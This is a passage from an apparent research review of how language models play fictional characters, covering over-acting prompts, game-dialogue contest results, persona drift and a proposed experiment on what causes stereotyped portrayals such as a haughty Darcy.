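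Models can also make different characters speak alike. *PersonaArena* (2026), which tests role-play with invented people, includes Henry Long, who should sound practical. The model had him say that someone's foot-tapping "fades into the room's calibrated rhythm", and the evaluation marked this as too literary. Large models did better with a songwriter and with an anxious woman whose hesitation shows in her body and the objects around her. *PersonaArena* suggests that such characters are easier because their feelings are visible and lead to action, unlike ordinary indecision. This explanation fits the difficulty models had with Cersei's silence, but a few examples can't establish it.

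### Instructions to act more or less

When a character shrinks to one trait, television fans call it Flanderization, after Ned Flanders of *The Simpsons*, a friendly neighbour whose religion gradually took over his personality. Buakhaw, Kerdthaisong and colleagues (2025), in *Deflanderization for Game Dialogue*, tried to prevent it with a prompt that tells a model to hold back from excessive role-play and attend to the task. They entered a contest for video game characters, who must chat with the player and do practical tasks such as selling a sword.

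Their entries came second in two categories and fourth in another. But the entries also used other prompting techniques or a fine-tuned model, so their ranks don't show what the prompt against over-acting contributed.

Another team in the same contest, Ruangtanusak, Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul (2025), measured the effect of its prompts more carefully. In *Talk Less, Call Right*, they found that GPT-4o mini often made a character talk when it should first have looked something up in the game's software. The model missed a necessary lookup six times in the 13 exchanges they examined. Their best prompt separates the character's voice from the available actions and requires the model to do any lookup before the character speaks.

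| Prompt | Practical tasks | Conversation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest's starting prompt | 0.442 | 0.597 | 0.519 |
| Basic description of the role | 0.451 | 0.595 | 0.523 |
| Description with advice on using the software | 0.448 | 0.617 | 0.533 |
| Strict rules | 0.531 | 0.611 | 0.571 |

The strict rules helped mainly with practical tasks. They raised the conversation score by only 0.014, and the description with advice did slightly better there. When a player asked how strong the Hunter's Bow is, the character originally answered that its attack is 8. Under the strict rules, it said the bow's power was "well-suited for quick hunts", which sounds more like a shopkeeper but leaves out the number. These results show that a prompt can make a character do its job before talking, but they provide almost no evidence that a prompt can make the character less of a stereotype.

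The effect of telling a model to act with more or less emotion can vary by personality trait and by role. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) combined personality traits with an emotional or rational style and had models speak as a salesperson, a customer or an ordinary chat partner. The emotional style tended to strengthen extraversion and agreeableness in every role, but it weakened conscientiousness only in the chat partner and strengthened openness only in the customer. An instruction to "show more feeling" could therefore strengthen one of a character's traits and weaken another, and the developer might not be able to predict which.

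The acting prompt in *ANIMASK*, which Zhang and colleagues intended to be neutral, should discourage over-acting, but it may also have encouraged some of the restraint they attribute to the models. It asks for "Fidelity over drama", tells the model never to add drama for its own sake, and says that caution, hesitation, refusal, waiting and de-escalation are all acceptable if the character would choose them. It doesn't say that recklessness is equally acceptable. Zhang and colleagues could check the prompt's effect by running the same decisions with a prompt that lists bold choices instead, or with no list.

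An instruction may also weaken as a conversation continues. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that a model playing a character drifts towards the way it behaves without a role, so a prompt that prevents over-acting in the first few replies may do little after a hundred replies.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

To find out how much each cause contributes, researchers could have versions of one base model play the same scenes with no profile, a profile covering the whole book, or one written for the scene. They could test each of these conditions on the pretrained model and its assistant version, both with and without further training on novelists' dialogue, for a total of twelve combinations.

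The acting instructions would have to stay the same throughout. Since a pretrained model hasn't been trained to follow instructions, every version could receive the scene as an unfinished script. Dialogue training also teaches a model the format of a scene, so the researchers would also need to compare these versions with models trained on synthetic dialogue in the same format. Readers who know the book could then mark the traits in each performance without knowing which model produced it.

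Researchers might count how many of Darcy's lines are haughty in the Pemberley scenes. If the whole-book profile causes the stereotype, replacing it with the scene profile should reduce the haughtiness in every model. If assistant training causes it, the pretrained model should produce fewer haughty lines with the same profile. If the models lack authentic material, dialogue training should help whatever the profile says.

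The causes may also depend on each other. Let $H$ be the percentage of haughty lines. The researchers could calculate how much more harm the whole-book profile does after assistant training than before it:

$$I = (H_{\text{book, assistant}} - H_{\text{scene, assistant}}) - (H_{\text{book, pretrained}} - H_{\text{scene, pretrained}})$$

Suppose the assistant's Darcy is haughty in 60% of his lines with the whole-book profile and 20% with the scene profile, while the pretrained model's figures are 25% and 20%. Then $I$ is (60 − 20) − (25 − 20), or 35 percentage points. The whole-book profile alone would add only 5 points, and assistant training would add none with the scene profile, so most of the increase in Darcy's haughtiness would come from combining the two.

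Nobody appears to have run the full experiment. Several studies have covered parts of it:

| Study | Profile | Assistant training | Dialogue training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (CoSER) | Same | Same | With and without the novelists' dialogue |
| Zhang and colleagues | With and without | Different finished models | None added |
| Song and colleagues | Several kinds of background | Same | With and without machine-written responses |
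| Jun and colleagues | Original and rewritten | Before and after preference tuning | None added |

Jun and colleagues came closest to separating the effects of the model and the profile, although they rewrote profiles for one pair of models and compared stages of training in another. They also reversed the morality of only one part of a profile, such as the character's goals. This changed the scores about half as much as rewriting the whole profile did. As with whole profiles, making a character immoral lowered the scores more than making one moral raised them. A few lines of a profile can therefore matter a great deal, but how much may depend on what the model learned to avoid. Jun and colleagues acknowledge that immoral profiles also contain more conflict and manipulation, which may be harder to play regardless of training.

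The comparison of OLMo before and after preference tuning would be a good place to start. Researchers could add a version with no assistant training, fine-tune each version on CoSER's dialogue, and test them all with both whole-book and scene-specific profiles.
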